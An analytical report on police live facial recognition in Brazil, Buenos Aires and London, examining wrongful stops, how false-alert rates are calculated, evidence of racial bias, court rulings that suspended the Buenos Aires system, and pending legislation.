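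Bahia publishes no count of people wrongly stopped, so the evidence consists of individual cases. Pereira (2025), in *Dispersão da tecnologia de reconhecimento facial no âmbito da segurança pública brasileira*, describes one that a local television station broadcast in November 2019. Police stopped a teenager in Salvador's metro after he was misidentified from camera images as a drug dealer, and took him to a police station. His mother said he was afterwards afraid to go to school or take the bus or metro.

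SSP-BA's *Portaria nº 291 de 12 de dezembro de 2024* (2024), an order that governs how police respond to alerts for people with outstanding warrants, requires officers to report the place and time of every response, how the alarm closed and a classification of the outcome. Instead of relying on anecdotes, the department should now be able to use these records to calculate the share of responses that ended in a mistake, much as São Paulo does.

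The same order classifies the process as "reserved" and restricts the operating procedure to members of the state security system. A lawyer for someone police wrongly stopped in Salvador therefore cannot look up what the operator had to check before sending a patrol. Police have reasons to keep some details from fugitives, such as where the cameras are weak, but those reasons do not apply to the number of errors.

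### Rio de Janeiro

Rio's first trial also dates from 2019, when Wilson Witzel's government installed dozens of cameras in Copacabana. CESeC concluded that the state's projects seemed to be a pretext for technological experiments, with no direct effect on its real safety problems. In January 2022 the military police sought an emergency contract for 22 cameras in the favela of Jacarezinho, where 28 people had died in a police raid the year before. O Panóptico objected that the plan did not specify how long the trial would last and that nobody had consulted the residents, according to Biometric Update's *Public face biometrics increase in Brazil, scrutinized for biases, rights impact*.

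The military police started a new system on 31 December 2023, for the New Year celebrations. At a state assembly hearing in 2024, Major Agdan Fernandes, who directs technology infrastructure at the police command centre, put the false positive rate at "9% to 10%". He reported 330 arrests and 137 cameras, according to Brasil de Fato.

The 10% figure means that about one in ten people whom officers stopped because of an alert was not the person sought. The share of alerts that are wrong is probably larger, because operators should have rejected some bad matches before officers approached anyone.

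Fernandes did not give the number of stops. If every correct stop ended in one of the 330 arrests, police made about 365 stops, of which 33 to 37 were mistakes. Both numbers would be higher if some correctly identified people went free because their warrants were out of date. The error rate is about four times the 2.3% of stops that São Paulo attributes to face errors, although the two authorities may define an error differently.

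In one of those stops, in April 2024, police approached Daiane de Souza Melo at a state conference on racial equality because the system had matched her with a wanted person. Melo coordinates racial equality policy for the city of Nova Iguaçu. According to Transparência Brasil, the officers took her to a police station. She told the hearing that she had already read about cameras failing to recognise Black faces properly.

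When asked how many of the people wrongly flagged were Black, Fernandes said the force had no such data because race is "self-declared". But Brazil's census also relies on self-declaration, and officers could ask people their race after establishing that they had stopped the wrong person.

Fernandes argued that the force's procedures reduce the harm from false positives and that regulation could lower the false positive rate further. The hearing was about a bill that would require an impact report on how these systems handle personal data. The military police proposed 12 changes to the bill, including a ban on arrests based on a facial recognition match alone, and state deputy Carlos Minc promised to include them all. Dani Monteiro, who chairs the assembly's human rights committee, opposes the technology but supported debating the rules.

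Such a ban would be welcome, but it would not have helped Melo much. In a live system, the legal ground for an arrest is the warrant, and the match only suggests that the passer-by is the person named in it. Officers can comply with the ban by taking someone to the station and checking their identity before formally arresting them, but by then the person has already been held for some hours. Requiring officers to check identity on the spot, using documents or a portable fingerprint reader, would address the problem more directly.

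### Sergipe

Of the three states, only Sergipe, Bahia's northern neighbour, switched its system off. The best-known mistake there happened in April 2024, during the state football championship final at the Lourival Batista stadium in the capital, Aracaju.

The Brasilians' *Risks of Facial Recognition Technologies*, a reprint of an article by the public news agency Agência Brasil, reports that military police removed João Antônio Trindade Bastos, a 23-year-old personal trainer, from the stands and took him to a room. They searched him roughly, made him answer questions to prove who he was, and checked all his documents. They told him only afterwards that the stadium's facial recognition system had mistaken him for a fugitive.

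Ordinary identity papers showed that the match was wrong, and officers could have asked for them at his seat. Instead, they treated the match as settled until the documents contradicted it, when they should have checked it first. They also didn't tell him why they had stopped him until the end, so for most of the encounter he could not point out that the camera had confused him with someone else.

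Bastos, who is Black, described the incident on social media. The reaction led the state government to suspend the military police's use of the technology, though no court or auditor had ordered it to. According to news reports at the time, the technology had by then helped to detain more than ten people.

Agência Brasil's article appeared about a year later and mentions neither compensation for Bastos nor a return of the system. Sergipe was also one of four states that did not respond to a survey of state governments, conducted between July and December 2024 for the study that the article describes. Under the constitution, public bodies are liable for damage that their agents cause, but the person affected has to sue. Transparência Brasil argues that this liability covers wrongful stops caused by facial recognition.

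Police in Aracaju had made a similar mistake five months before the final, in November 2023, during a music festival called Pré-Caju. *Surveillance Algorithms* reports that military police surrounded Gildeane Taislane Santos, a young Black woman, at a beachfront venue, took her phone, smashed her glass and put her in a police car. She told them they were wrong, but she had no identification with her, and they recognised the mistake only when her parents brought it to the station. Transparência Brasil describes a woman in Sergipe whom police mistook for a wanted person twice at one event, and who urinated in terror during one of the stops. It dates this to 2024, but may be referring to Santos.

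Campaigners' guidance now reflects such cases. In one guide, the digital rights group Access Now advises people to ask why police are detaining them, identify themselves, have bystanders film, and tell someone that police have detained them by mistake.

### The defenders' study and the figures people repeat

Sergipe did not respond to *Mapeando a Vigilância Biométrica*, by CESeC and the Federal Public Defender's Office. The study counted at least 376 active facial recognition projects in April 2025, which could monitor nearly 83 million people, about 40% of Brazil's population. The states that replied accounted for R$160 million of public spending. Transparência Brasil puts Bahia's spending alone at almost four times that amount, so the replies must have left out a great deal. Pereira reports that O Panóptico counted R$969 million, more than half of it in Bahia.

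CESeC found 24 cases between 2019 and April 2025 in which facial recognition had failed. São Paulo's city government recorded 23 face errors in just six months, so the 24 can be only a small fraction of the national total. Some details of the publicised cases are also uncertain. Transparência Brasil dates the detention of the 80-year-old man in São Paulo to April 2025, but AFP dates it to December. If April is right, his case falls within the city's first reporting period.

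The Agência Brasil article quotes a claim by the defenders and CESeC that more than half of the police stops prompted by facial recognition in Brazil were cases of mistaken identity. The article doesn't give the number of stops, the place or the period, and the original count has not been traced.

The claim does not match the published figures. Rio's police reported errors of up to 10%, and in São Paulo face errors and stale warrants together make up about 8% of stops. Both figures come from the authorities that run the cameras, who have an interest in low numbers, but the undercount would have to be enormous for the true rate to exceed 50%. The claim more plausibly comes from early trials. At Bahia's 2019 Carnival, police arrested only one of the 32 people they took in, and a few results like that would push an average above half. Without the underlying count, the claim should not serve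 as an error rate for Brazil today.

The figure that four in five wrongly arrested people were Black is based on witnesses identifying suspects from photographs, not on software matches. Biometric Update's article on Rio attributes it to public defenders' groups but describes it as a share of unjust arrests "involving facial recognition". The figure matches a 2021 survey by the national council of chief public defenders and Rio's public defenders, which covered people jailed between 2012 and 2020 after a victim or witness wrongly picked out their photograph. For most of that period, Brazilian police were not yet making arrests with live facial recognition.

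The two procedures are easy to confuse in Portuguese because both are called *reconhecimento* (recognition). In *Justiça no banco dos réus*, a dissertation on wrongful convictions, Limp (2025) even refers to "facial recognition" by photographic means. The survey is strong evidence of racial bias in how police stations handle photographs, but it provides no evidence about the error rate of a camera system.

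A third figure, often cited beside it, is that 90.5% of people arrested through facial recognition were Black. Pereira traces it to a 2019 study by Pablo Nunes, now CESeC's general coordinator, for a network of security observatories. This figure does concern software, but it counts all arrests, including correct ones, so it does not measure errors either. Many of the arrests took place in Bahia, where about four-fifths of residents are Black or brown, so the racial disparity is smaller than it appears.

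Lima attributes racial bias partly to the database, which lists people with outstanding warrants and reflects a mostly Black prison population. She describes the database as training the algorithm. A watchlist does not do this, but if most faces on it are Black, Black passers-by will resemble more of them and face more false alerts, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone.

### National law

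Brazil has no national law on police facial recognition. Its detailed rules cover identification of a suspect by a victim or witness. Article 226 of the Code of Criminal Procedure requires the witness to describe the person first, then view the suspect beside others who look similar, where possible. Courts long treated this as a recommendation. In 2020 the Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for most non-constitutional questions, ruled that police must follow it, and in 2025 it made that ruling binding on lower courts. An identification that breaks the rules cannot support a conviction, though a judge may still convict on independent evidence.

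In 2022 the National Justice Council, which oversees the courts, adopted guidelines (Resolution 484) on how to carry out these identifications and how judges should weigh them. Ramos (2024), in *O reconhecimento de pessoas como fonte de injustiças criminais*, discusses the albums of suspects' photographs that police show to witnesses, and names Black and poor people as the main victims of badly conducted identifications.

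These rules would matter if police ran a retrospective search and then showed the top candidate's photograph to a witness. They hardly affect the cameras in Salvador or Copacabana, because a live alert involves no witness. A judge has already issued the warrant, and the officer on the street only has to decide whether the person flagged is the one named in it.

Data protection law leaves much the same gap. The 2018 general law (LGPD) treats biometric data as sensitive, but Article 4 exempts processing for public security and criminal investigation, leaving those uses to a specific law that Congress has never passed. *Surveillance Algorithms* concludes that the national data protection authority (ANPD) has no direct power over police facial recognition projects.

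Transparência Brasil reads the exemption more narrowly. It argues that the LGPD's principles still apply, including the requirements that authorities collect only the data they need and account for its use. It says the ANPD took this view in a 2023 technical note, and adds that the law limits private companies' processing of data for policing and imposes reporting duties when they are involved. The argument has a sound basis, but without a specific law, someone police wrongly stop has no clear procedure for enforcing those principles against the force.

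### The AI bill

The Senate approved a general bill on artificial intelligence, PL 2338/2023, in December 2024. It prohibits real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces as an "excessive risk", with exceptions that include criminal investigations, people caught in the act of a crime, searches for missing people and the recapture of fugitives. The last exception alone would cover most of what the Bahia system does. The public defenders and CESeC therefore argue that the text works as a broad authorisation, and Transparência Brasil adds that the excepted uses fall outside the bill's system of governance.

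By contrast, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the bill's rapporteur in the Chamber of Deputies, called the Senate's text "too restrictive" in November 2025 and said that limiting facial recognition would harm public security. The public defenders and CESeC want a specific national law, regular independent audits, prior judicial authorisation for using the results in investigations, and limits on how long authorities keep biometric data. Judicial authorisation would do little about false alerts in a system that already searches for people under judges' warrants. Independent audits would do more, since auditors could obtain the outcome records that Bahia's order requires but keeps from the public.

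The Chamber has repeatedly put off the vote. In June 2026 its president, Hugo Motta, made a vote conditional on agreement with the Senate while Ribeiro's report was still unfinished, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026). In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported a postponement until after the October elections. On 1 October the bill was still before the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

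A narrower bill, PL 1828/23, reached the Chamber's plenary agenda in July 2026. Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara pode votar projeto que regulamenta uso de câmeras de reconhecimento facial* (2026) describes a bill that would allow facial recognition cameras in stations, trains, public streets and public buildings, with human intervention, but forbid "mass surveillance". Since street cameras scan everyone who passes, the effect of that ban would depend on how the law defined the term. Searches for missing people would need a formal request and a time limit, and would have to be open to audit. The Chamber's summary mentions no equivalent condition for searches for fugitives, which led police to Bastos and Melo.

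## The suspended system in Buenos Aires

Sergipe's government switched off its cameras after a public outcry. In Buenos Aires, a judge suspended a similar system in April 2022 and ordered police examiners to copy its databases and check whose faces were in them.

The city launched its fugitive facial recognition system, known by its Spanish initials SRFP, on 25 April 2019. Horacio Rodríguez Larreta, then head of the city government, presented it as a tool only for finding fugitives, according to *Controles al reconocimiento facial* (Abel, 2026). Most of the public evidence about how it worked is in two rulings from one lawsuit, the first-instance judgment in *O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA* (Juzgado de 1ra Instancia en lo Contencioso Administrativo y Tributario Nº 4, 2022) and the appeal judgment of the same name (Cámara de Apelaciones en lo CATyRC, 2023).

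### From an identity number to a face

The names on the watchlist came from CONARC, a national register of arrest orders and of defendants who have failed to appear in court. Courts across Argentina supply its entries. Every morning at seven, the city's computers collected the changes to the register. The entries contain no photographs, so the computers sent each new identity number to the national population registry, RENAPER, which returned the photograph held under that number. Gastón Navarro, a city technology official, told a judge, "You send an ID number and it returns a face."

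The city licensed the software from Danaide. The underlying face recognition reportedly came from NtechLab, according to Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires's facial recognition system to be examined by court*. The licence covered 300 cameras at a time, and police could switch it among the roughly 9,500 cameras in the network.

When an alert came in, a police operator at the monitoring centre radioed an officer on the street, who held the person and checked their identity. Police then consulted the court that wanted the person, and the court ordered an arrest or a release. On paper, this check was stricter than São Paulo's, because a court had to confirm the order before any formal arrest.

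### Guillermo Ibarrola

In 2019 police arrested Guillermo Ibarrola as he left a train station in Buenos Aires. They accused him of a robbery hundreds of miles away, in a place he had never visited, according to The Star's *Reboot of Buenos Aires facial recognition plan fuels privacy fears* (2024). Biometric Update's *Problems in Argentina's justice system exacerbated by public facial recognition* reports that police held him in brutal conditions for six days before taking him to the city where the robbery had happened. Officials discovered only there that they had the wrong man, and he received a coffee and a bus ticket home.

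The wanted man was also called Guillermo Ibarrola, and somebody had entered the wrong identity number in his record. "The facial recognition system worked correctly, the database was wrong," Ibarrola said in an article on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's website. He is probably right, because if the city's computers sent his number to RENAPER, they received his photograph, and the system then correctly matched his face to it.

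The officer's check would not have caught the mistake either, because Ibarrola's face matched the photograph and his name and number matched the arrest order. To catch it, somebody had to compare him with information that did not depend on the number, such as the suspect's fingerprints or a description in the case file. This should have happened during the call to the court, but a clerk who only confirmed that the order was active would have missed the mistake.

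### Other wrong records

The city's ombudsman, the Defensoría del Pueblo, collected similar complaints, and Juzgado Nº 4 summarised five of them:

- On 7 May 2019 police stopped a man at Retiro underground station over an arrest order for somebody with a different surname.
- Police held another man twice because of an error in the register, once for several hours and once for about two.
- On 31 May police held a woman for an hour over an order for somebody else. A court had already dismissed the case against that other person in April.
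- On 25 June they held a man for more than three hours, and took his fingerprints and photograph, over an armed robbery case from 2002 that carried his identity number by mistake.
- On 10 July eight officers ran after a woman and held her for an hour on an order that a court had cancelled.

Before loading a photograph, the city could have compared the name in the register with the name that RENAPER held for the same number. This check would have prevented the stop on 7 May, but it would not have caught the error in Ibarrola's case because the two men shared a name.

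Errors in the register were hard to correct. In three of the five cases, the ombudsman found the faulty entry still active months after the stop, and in two of those three, officials had already written to have it removed. While an entry stayed active, the person could set off an alert at any camera in the system. The ombudsman could check the entries because the justice ministry published the register every day. In 2021 the ministry stopped publishing it to protect the privacy of the people listed, which also made it harder for people to find out that they were on it by mistake.

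The national registry that runs CONARC acknowledged the problem in November 2019, saying that courts had issued some orders without an identity number and others with personal details that did not match RENAPER's. A clean-up in 2020 cut the register from 46,000 entries to 33,000. The city put the reduced total at 19,000 and said it had helped to remove minor offences, so not all the deleted entries were errors.

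### What the official figures count

| Figure | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 3,059 | to 15 August 2019 | alerts |
| 1,648 | to 30 October 2019 | people police handed over to the courts |
| 141 | same official note as the 1,648 | "false positives" |
| 2,048 | from April 2019, as the city later told the court | people police identified and handed over |
| 0 | from September 2019 | false positives, according to the city |

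If every stop ended in either a handover or a false positive, police stopped about 1,790 people and 8% of the stops were mistakes. The share was almost the same in São Paulo, where outdated warrants caused most of the releases.

The official count does not distinguish false face matches from incorrect records, so it is unclear what kind of mistakes the 141 were. The Centro de Estudios Legales y Sociales (CELS), a human rights organisation that joined the lawsuit, attributed them to the technology. The article on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's site refers to at least 140 errors in the database, which are probably the same cases.

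The Observatorio de Derecho Informático Argentino (ODIA), which started the lawsuit, divided 1,648 by 3,059 and concluded that the system was only 54% effective. This calculation is unsound because the two totals end on different dates and, as the city pointed out, one person could set off several alerts during a stop, while others left before an officer reached them. The share of alerts that were false and the number of faces scanned are unknown.

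The city's figure of zero false positives is no more informative. The city told the court that technical improvements had ended false positives in September 2019, and that any wrongful detentions since then resulted from data entry errors in CONARC. A detention like Ibarrola's would therefore not count as a false positive. The figure also covers only a short period, because regular use ended in March 2020.

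Juzgado Nº 4 also lists the answers of 17 criminal courts asked whether the system had been useful to them. Three had found it useful, nine had not used it and five had no records or relevant data. This is weak evidence against the system, because some courts may have received fugitives without knowing that they had been found through it.

### The lawsuit and the inspection

In April 2020 the city suspended the system because people were wearing masks. That November a new city law, Law 6339, gave it a firmer legal basis and limited it to people in CONARC unless a judge ordered otherwise. ODIA sued the following month, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Judge declares Buenos Aires' Fugitive Facial Recognition System Unconstitutional*. It used an *amparo*, a fast procedure for protecting constitutional rights. CELS and two residents later joined. CELS told the court that Joseph Cannataci,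 the UN special rapporteur on privacy, had raised the problems with the system during a visit to Argentina.

The public prosecutor opposed an immediate suspension, partly because the city said the errors had stopped. To check this, Judge Roberto Gallardo requested records from the agencies involved and visited the monitoring centre. The first judgment dates the visit to November 2021, but the appeal judgment refers to 9 February 2022, which fits the order of events better because another judge had put the inspection on hold in November 2021.

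During the visit the security minister, Marcelo D'Alessandro, said that the data transfer was automatic and left no room for discretion. Navarro said that nobody could obtain a face by typing in an identity number. RENAPER's records then showed that the city's security ministry had requested data about 9.9 million times since April 2019. The CONARC lists that the justice ministry gave the court had about 35,000 entries in April 2019 and about 40,000 when that ministry replied.

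Gallardo suspended the system on 11 April 2022 and ordered the Airport Security Police, a national force, to seize a copy of its data and examine it. The cameras were already off, so in practice the suspension stopped the city from restarting them. The city accused Gallardo of bias, and its highest court removed him from the case that July, as La Nación's *Reconocimiento facial* (2022) reported. The case passed to Judge Elena Liberatori, who relied on the examiners' report.

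### What the examiners found

The system's search engine contained records of 40,689 people. Of these, 8,045, or about one in five, had identity numbers that did not appear in the CONARC lists given to the court. A separate file, which the city used to update the system from CONARC, had 7,414 such numbers. Liberatori added the two figures and concluded that the city had loaded 15,459 people without any legal basis. That total probably counts many people twice, because the update file supplied records to the search engine.

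Even the 8,045 may include people the city had good reason to list. According to the judgment, the justice ministry supplied two lists of everyone in CONARC, one as of its reply and one as of 25 April 2019. Someone a court added in June 2019 and removed in December would appear on neither.

Other findings are harder to explain innocently. The search engine held 84 records labelled "INTERPOL", some with photographs bearing the watermark of Peru's identity registry, and none of those people were in CONARC. Someone had manually and permanently erased 356 people's records, so nobody can now establish why the city was searching for them. Seventeen accounts had administrator rights, and the user list included names such as "Admin" and "Testing" that could not be traced to a person. The system had run sporadically until 12 December 2020, although officials had said it was off from April. Two city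 police officers observed the examination and agreed with its conclusion that the system had errors in how it added, removed and changed records. The city challenged the report.

The most widely repeated finding, that the city obtained the biometric data of seven million people, needs qualification. The 9.4 million requests up to December 2021 concerned about 7.1 million different identity numbers. But RENAPER told the court that it had a single connection with the ministry for every kind of query and did not record the purpose of each one. The city argued that the other queries had nothing to do with facial recognition. The ministry looked up a huge number of people without a documented reason, which is serious, but the requests do not show that cameras searched for seven million people, and the size of the search engine's database suggests that the cameras did not.

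### The city's defence

The city mainly argued that the courts and the national register, which it did not control, were responsible for the errors. The prosecutor largely agreed, and also blamed judicial authorities for prolonging detentions. Liberatori answered that the law allowed the system to search only for people in CONARC, so the city could not rely on a faulty register and disclaim responsibility for the consequences. Her argument was stronger, because the cameras made the register's errors far more dangerous.

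The city also argued that a wrongly flagged person was released on the spot within minutes. In the ombudsman's cases, people were held for between one and more than three hours, but the city attributed such cases to the register and did not count them as false positives.

The city's technical claims were weaker. It said that the software identified biometric data and "not mere resemblances", and therefore had no error threshold. All such software scores resemblance, and the city said in its reply to the lawsuit that alerts depended on the similarity settings. It also cited an ISO 9001 certificate, but that standard covers how an organisation manages quality, not how accurately software matches faces. The city said that it could not see the source code because it had only bought a licence. ODIA replied that the city therefore had no basis for saying that the system did not discriminate. The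 city could have tested this without the code by running photographs of known people through the software, as the National Physical Laboratory does in Britain.

The strongest point in the city's favour was that it had handed 2,048 people over to the courts, some of them wanted for homicide or sexual abuse. The city argued that choosing policing tools was up to elected politicians, and the judges partly agreed.

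### The conditions for a restart

Liberatori ruled on 7 September 2022 that the city had acted unconstitutionally by introducing the system without the safeguards the law required. She also annulled everything the ministry had done with the system without a verifiable court order. She objected to the premature launch, not to facial recognition as such.

Almost every control on the system had failed. The city legislature had never set up the monitoring committee that Law 6339 provided for. The ombudsman had signed an audit agreement in March 2020, weeks before the shutdown, but had not received the information it was legally entitled to. The ministry's internal auditor had not been involved. The city had commissioned an audit from the University of La Plata in 2021, after the system was shut down, but gave the court no final report.

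The judge made any restart conditional on a working committee and an ombudsman able to do its job. In her reasoning she also called for an official register of the data, a study of the effects on personal data, and a public debate.

On 28 April 2023 the Cámara de Apelaciones rejected the appeals by the city and the prosecutor. It also refused some claimants' request to strike the system down, calling that premature before the legal controls had begun to operate. It added two conditions at CELS's request. The oversight bodies must test whether the software affects people differently depending on their personal characteristics, and the city must explain the system to neighbourhood security forums and pass residents' comments to the ministry.

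None of the formal conditions requires anyone to check the identity numbers in CONARC before police act on them. Liberatori expected the oversight bodies to deal with faulty records, but the software test that the appeal court added would not have prevented any of the five stops she described or Ibarrola's arrest.

By February 2024 the conditions were still unmet. A court kept the system off because the parties had not agreed on how to audit it, and told the city and the civil society groups to draw up an institutional framework and a budget (Biometric Update, *Buenos Aires' controversial facial recognition network remains in limbo*). The suspension was still in force at the end of December 2025, when several provinces were adopting similar systems (Brodersen, 2025, *Reconocimiento facial*).

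The system's status in 2026 is less clear. Perfil's *La vigilancia de Javier Milei y Jorge Macri* (September 2026) lists facial recognition among the tools that the national and city governments have expanded, and cites Amnesty International's warning about a lack of controls and transparency. The article describes both governments' surveillance as a whole and does not establish that the city has switched the fugitive system back on.

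## Live facial recognition in London

The judges in Buenos Aires refused to let the cameras restart until a committee was overseeing them and the software had been tested for differences between groups of people. London's Metropolitan Police already has a laboratory test of that kind, a published policy and a public log of its deployments, so outsiders can check its record more closely than any in Brazil or Argentina. The force first tried live facial recognition in 2016 and made the system fully operational in January 2020. Davies (2019), in *Over 80% of facial recognition suspects flagged by London's Met Police*, reported that researchers whom the force commissioned to study the early trials found that 81% of the people flagged were innocent.

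### From hotspot to alert

Under the policy in force since September 2024, an officer who wants to deploy the cameras applies in writing, and an authorising officer must decide that the deployment is proportionate. Holgate and Farbey explain that the policy allows three uses. Most deployments target a crime hotspot, a small area where the crime rate, or its rate of increase, is in the top quarter for the local police command. To find hotspots, the force divides the map of London into hexagons 400 metres from corner to corner and scores each one on the number of crimes over three years, the harm they caused and the number of days on which they happened. The force may also use the cameras to protect an event or an important site, such as the Notting Hill Carnival or Heathrow Airport, or to find a particular person if it has intelligence that they are nearby.

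Each use has its own watchlist rules. At a hotspot, the list may include people wanted by the courts, people suspected of serious crimes or of offences common in the area, and people under court orders whom police could arrest for breaching them. Staff delete the list within 24 hours of the deployment, which prevents an old list from staying in use. However, someone whose warrant had been cancelled could still appear on the next list if nobody had corrected the source database.

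The force normally announces deployments in advance and puts up signs beside the cameras, which are usually mounted on a van. Under its policy, an alert must not lead automatically to a stop, but officers should generally approach the person unless they reject the match. An alert alone should not count as grounds for arrest, search or detention, so officers should make further enquiries first. In practice, they usually check identity on the pavement, whereas São Paulo's guards take doubtful cases to a police station.

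### What the log records

The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists the place, watchlist size, threshold, estimated number of faces scanned, and numbers of true and false alerts for each deployment. In Harlesden on 26 June, the cameras scanned an estimated 5,414 faces and produced six alerts, five true and one false. Police made four arrests. The log reports a false alert rate of 0.018% for that day because it divides false alerts by faces scanned, but 17% of the alerts were false.

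Nearly 40 alerts between January and August are listed as true but unconfirmed because no officer confirmed the match in person. If all of them were wrong, false alerts would make up about 2.1% of all alerts in those months instead of 0.5%.

The log also has a column for alerts that ended in "no action". At the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2026, about a third of the 221 alerts ended that way. Some of these people were probably obeying the court orders that put them on the list. Others may have been on it by mistake, or because of a warrant that a court had cancelled. São Paulo's city government counts stale warrants separately, and they were its largest category of error. London's log does not, so it could contain the same problem without anyone outside the force being able to see it. The log also omits the ethnicity of the people flagged and the length of each stop.

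### Per face and per alert

The Metropolitan Police's annual report covers September 2024 to September 2025. *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) reports 2,077 alerts, ten of them false, from 203 deployments. The force prefers to calculate the false alert rate as a share of the more than three million faces scanned, which gives 0.0003%.

| Deployments | Faces | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | Share of alerts that were false |
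|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, 1 January to 10 September 2024 | not given | not given | not given | 1 in 33,435 | 2.1% |
| Metropolitan Police, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | about 1 in 300,000 | 0.48% |
| Metropolitan Police, January to August 2026 | about 4 million | 2,372 | 13 | about 1 in 310,000 | 0.55% |
| Croydon fixed cameras, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | not given | 1 | 1 in 470,000 | not given |
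| British Transport Police pilot, 2026 | over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | about 1 in 330,000 | 100% |

The Metropolitan Police had not published a 2026 annual report by 19 November, when its documents page still listed the 2025 report as the latest, so the 2026 row comes from adding up the log entries. That row overlaps with the Croydon row, and its rates are almost the same as the previous year's.

Police arrested 962 people in the year the annual report covers, after 46% of alerts. Of these, 549 were wanted by the courts, 347 were wanted by the force and 85 had broken court-imposed conditions, with some people in more than one group. Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group that campaigns against the technology, objected that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. This is accurate, partly because police choose to put some people on the list to check whether they are obeying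 a court order. Jacques describes one such check in Lewisham, which found a registered sex offender using a browsing application that a court had banned him from using, and he went to prison.

None of the ten false alerts led to an arrest, and officers spoke to the six people they stopped for under five minutes each, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*. Officers therefore caught four of the errors before approaching anyone and resolved the other six by talking to the person. That is a much better record than São Paulo's, where guards took at least 59 misidentified people to police stations in a year. But the London figures come from the force, and the people it stopped have not given their own accounts.

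The Croydon pilot replaced the vans with cameras on lampposts and other street fixtures. Over 24 operations, police made 173 arrests, one every 35 minutes, and had one false alert, which did not lead to an arrest. The log lists 161 alerts from twelve deployments at North End, Croydon, between January and March 2026, which were probably half of the pilot. One of these alerts was false, so the share of false alerts was similar to that in the rest of London. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* also reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with a year earlier. Without a comparison with a similar area that had no cameras, this figure doesn't show whether the cameras caused the fall.

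British Transport Police, who police the railways, scanned more than 330,000 faces in a pilot at busy London stations. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that the system produced one alert, which was false. That is about the same rate of false alerts per face as the Metropolitan Police's system. But the Metropolitan Police get about one alert, true or false, for every 1,450 faces, and at that rate the stations would have produced some 230. The railway police may have used a much shorter watchlist, or one made up of people who rarely use those stations, or the system may have missed people who were there. A single false alert is too few to tell whether the software performed worse than on the streets.

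### The 2023 laboratory test

The Metropolitan Police's cameras use NeoFace, software made by the Japanese company NEC. The National Physical Laboratory tested it for the force and for South Wales Police. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes the test, which used the same five deployments in 2022 as the laboratory's later test of the Corsight software. The 405 volunteers walked past the cameras about 4,000 times in total. The laboratory ran the video against 178,000 custody photographs, with about 30,000 from each of six groups: Asian, Black and white men and women. No officers reviewed the matches, so the results describe the software alone.

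The table shows the results with the original face detection settings.

| Threshold | Listed people recognised | Asian volunteers falsely matched | Black volunteers falsely matched | White volunteers falsely matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 8 | 22 | 3 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Black volunteers made 29% of the walks, but at a threshold of 0.56 they were two-thirds of the people falsely matched. Mansfield found this imbalance statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce it. He recommended a threshold of 0.6 or above where operationally possible.

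At 0.60 and above, he found no significant imbalance and called the system equitable, but his counts at 0.60 are hard to reconcile with that conclusion. With slightly looser face detection settings, which raised recognition to 89%, the software falsely matched seven people. None were white, although white volunteers made 45% of the walks. If everyone had faced the same risk, the chance of that would be about 1.5%. All seven were aged 21 to 30, a group that made 26% of the walks. With equal risk, the chance that all seven would come from any one of the four age groups is about 1 in 4,000. The ethnicity result should be given less weight if the comparison was chosen after seeing the data, but the probability for age is too small to dismiss for that reason.

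Recognition of listed people varied less. Black women had the lowest rate, at 83%, against 90% for everyone else. The difference fell just short of statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.051). Volunteers under 21 were also recognised less often. Many were police cadets who came on the most crowded day, when taller people sometimes blocked the camera's view of them.

The Metropolitan Police used a threshold of 0.6 until June 2024, tried 0.62 for two weeks in July, and has used 0.64 since 25 July 2024. False alerts per face then fell to about a ninth of the earlier rate, but the higher threshold also missed more matches. In the laboratory, a threshold of 0.64 missed about one in five of the people on the watchlist who walked past. The deployment log has no measure of how many it misses on the street.

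The test provides very little evidence about fairness at a threshold of 0.64, because it produced no false alerts for any group at that threshold. Under Mansfield's criteria, a system that makes no errors is equitable by definition. But the test made only about 700 million comparisons between faces, while the deployments from January to August 2026 made about 70 billion, partly because watchlists had grown to between 17,000 and 18,700 faces in most deployments. Mansfield's forecasts for London assumed a list of 10,000. Errors too rare to appear in the test do occur in deployments, so the deployment figures are better evidence about the threshold the force uses.

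### Eight out of ten

The BBC reported that eight of the ten people falsely flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black. The force replied that the sample was very small and that any demographic imbalances were "not statistically significant". It is unclear from the passages the BBC quotes which comparison the force made.

A simple test is to assume that each false alert was equally likely to fall on anyone who walked past. The chance that eight or more of the ten false alerts would be for Black people then depends on what share of the people scanned were Black.

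| Black share of the people scanned | Chance of eight or more out of ten |
|---|---|
| 13.5%, the share of London's population in the 2021 census | 0.000004 |
| 40% | 0.012 |
| 50% | 0.055 |

The result is significant at the usual 5% level unless Black people made up at least about 49% of those scanned, or about 44% under a stricter test that allows for an imbalance in either direction. The force does not publish the ethnic make-up of the crowds it scans. The best available guide is research by Zoë Garbett, a Green Party member of the London Assembly who wants the cameras stopped. According to the London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026), she found that more than half of the 2024 deployments were in areas with above-average Black populations, including Thornton Heath (40%), Northumberland Park (36%) and Deptford High Street (34%).

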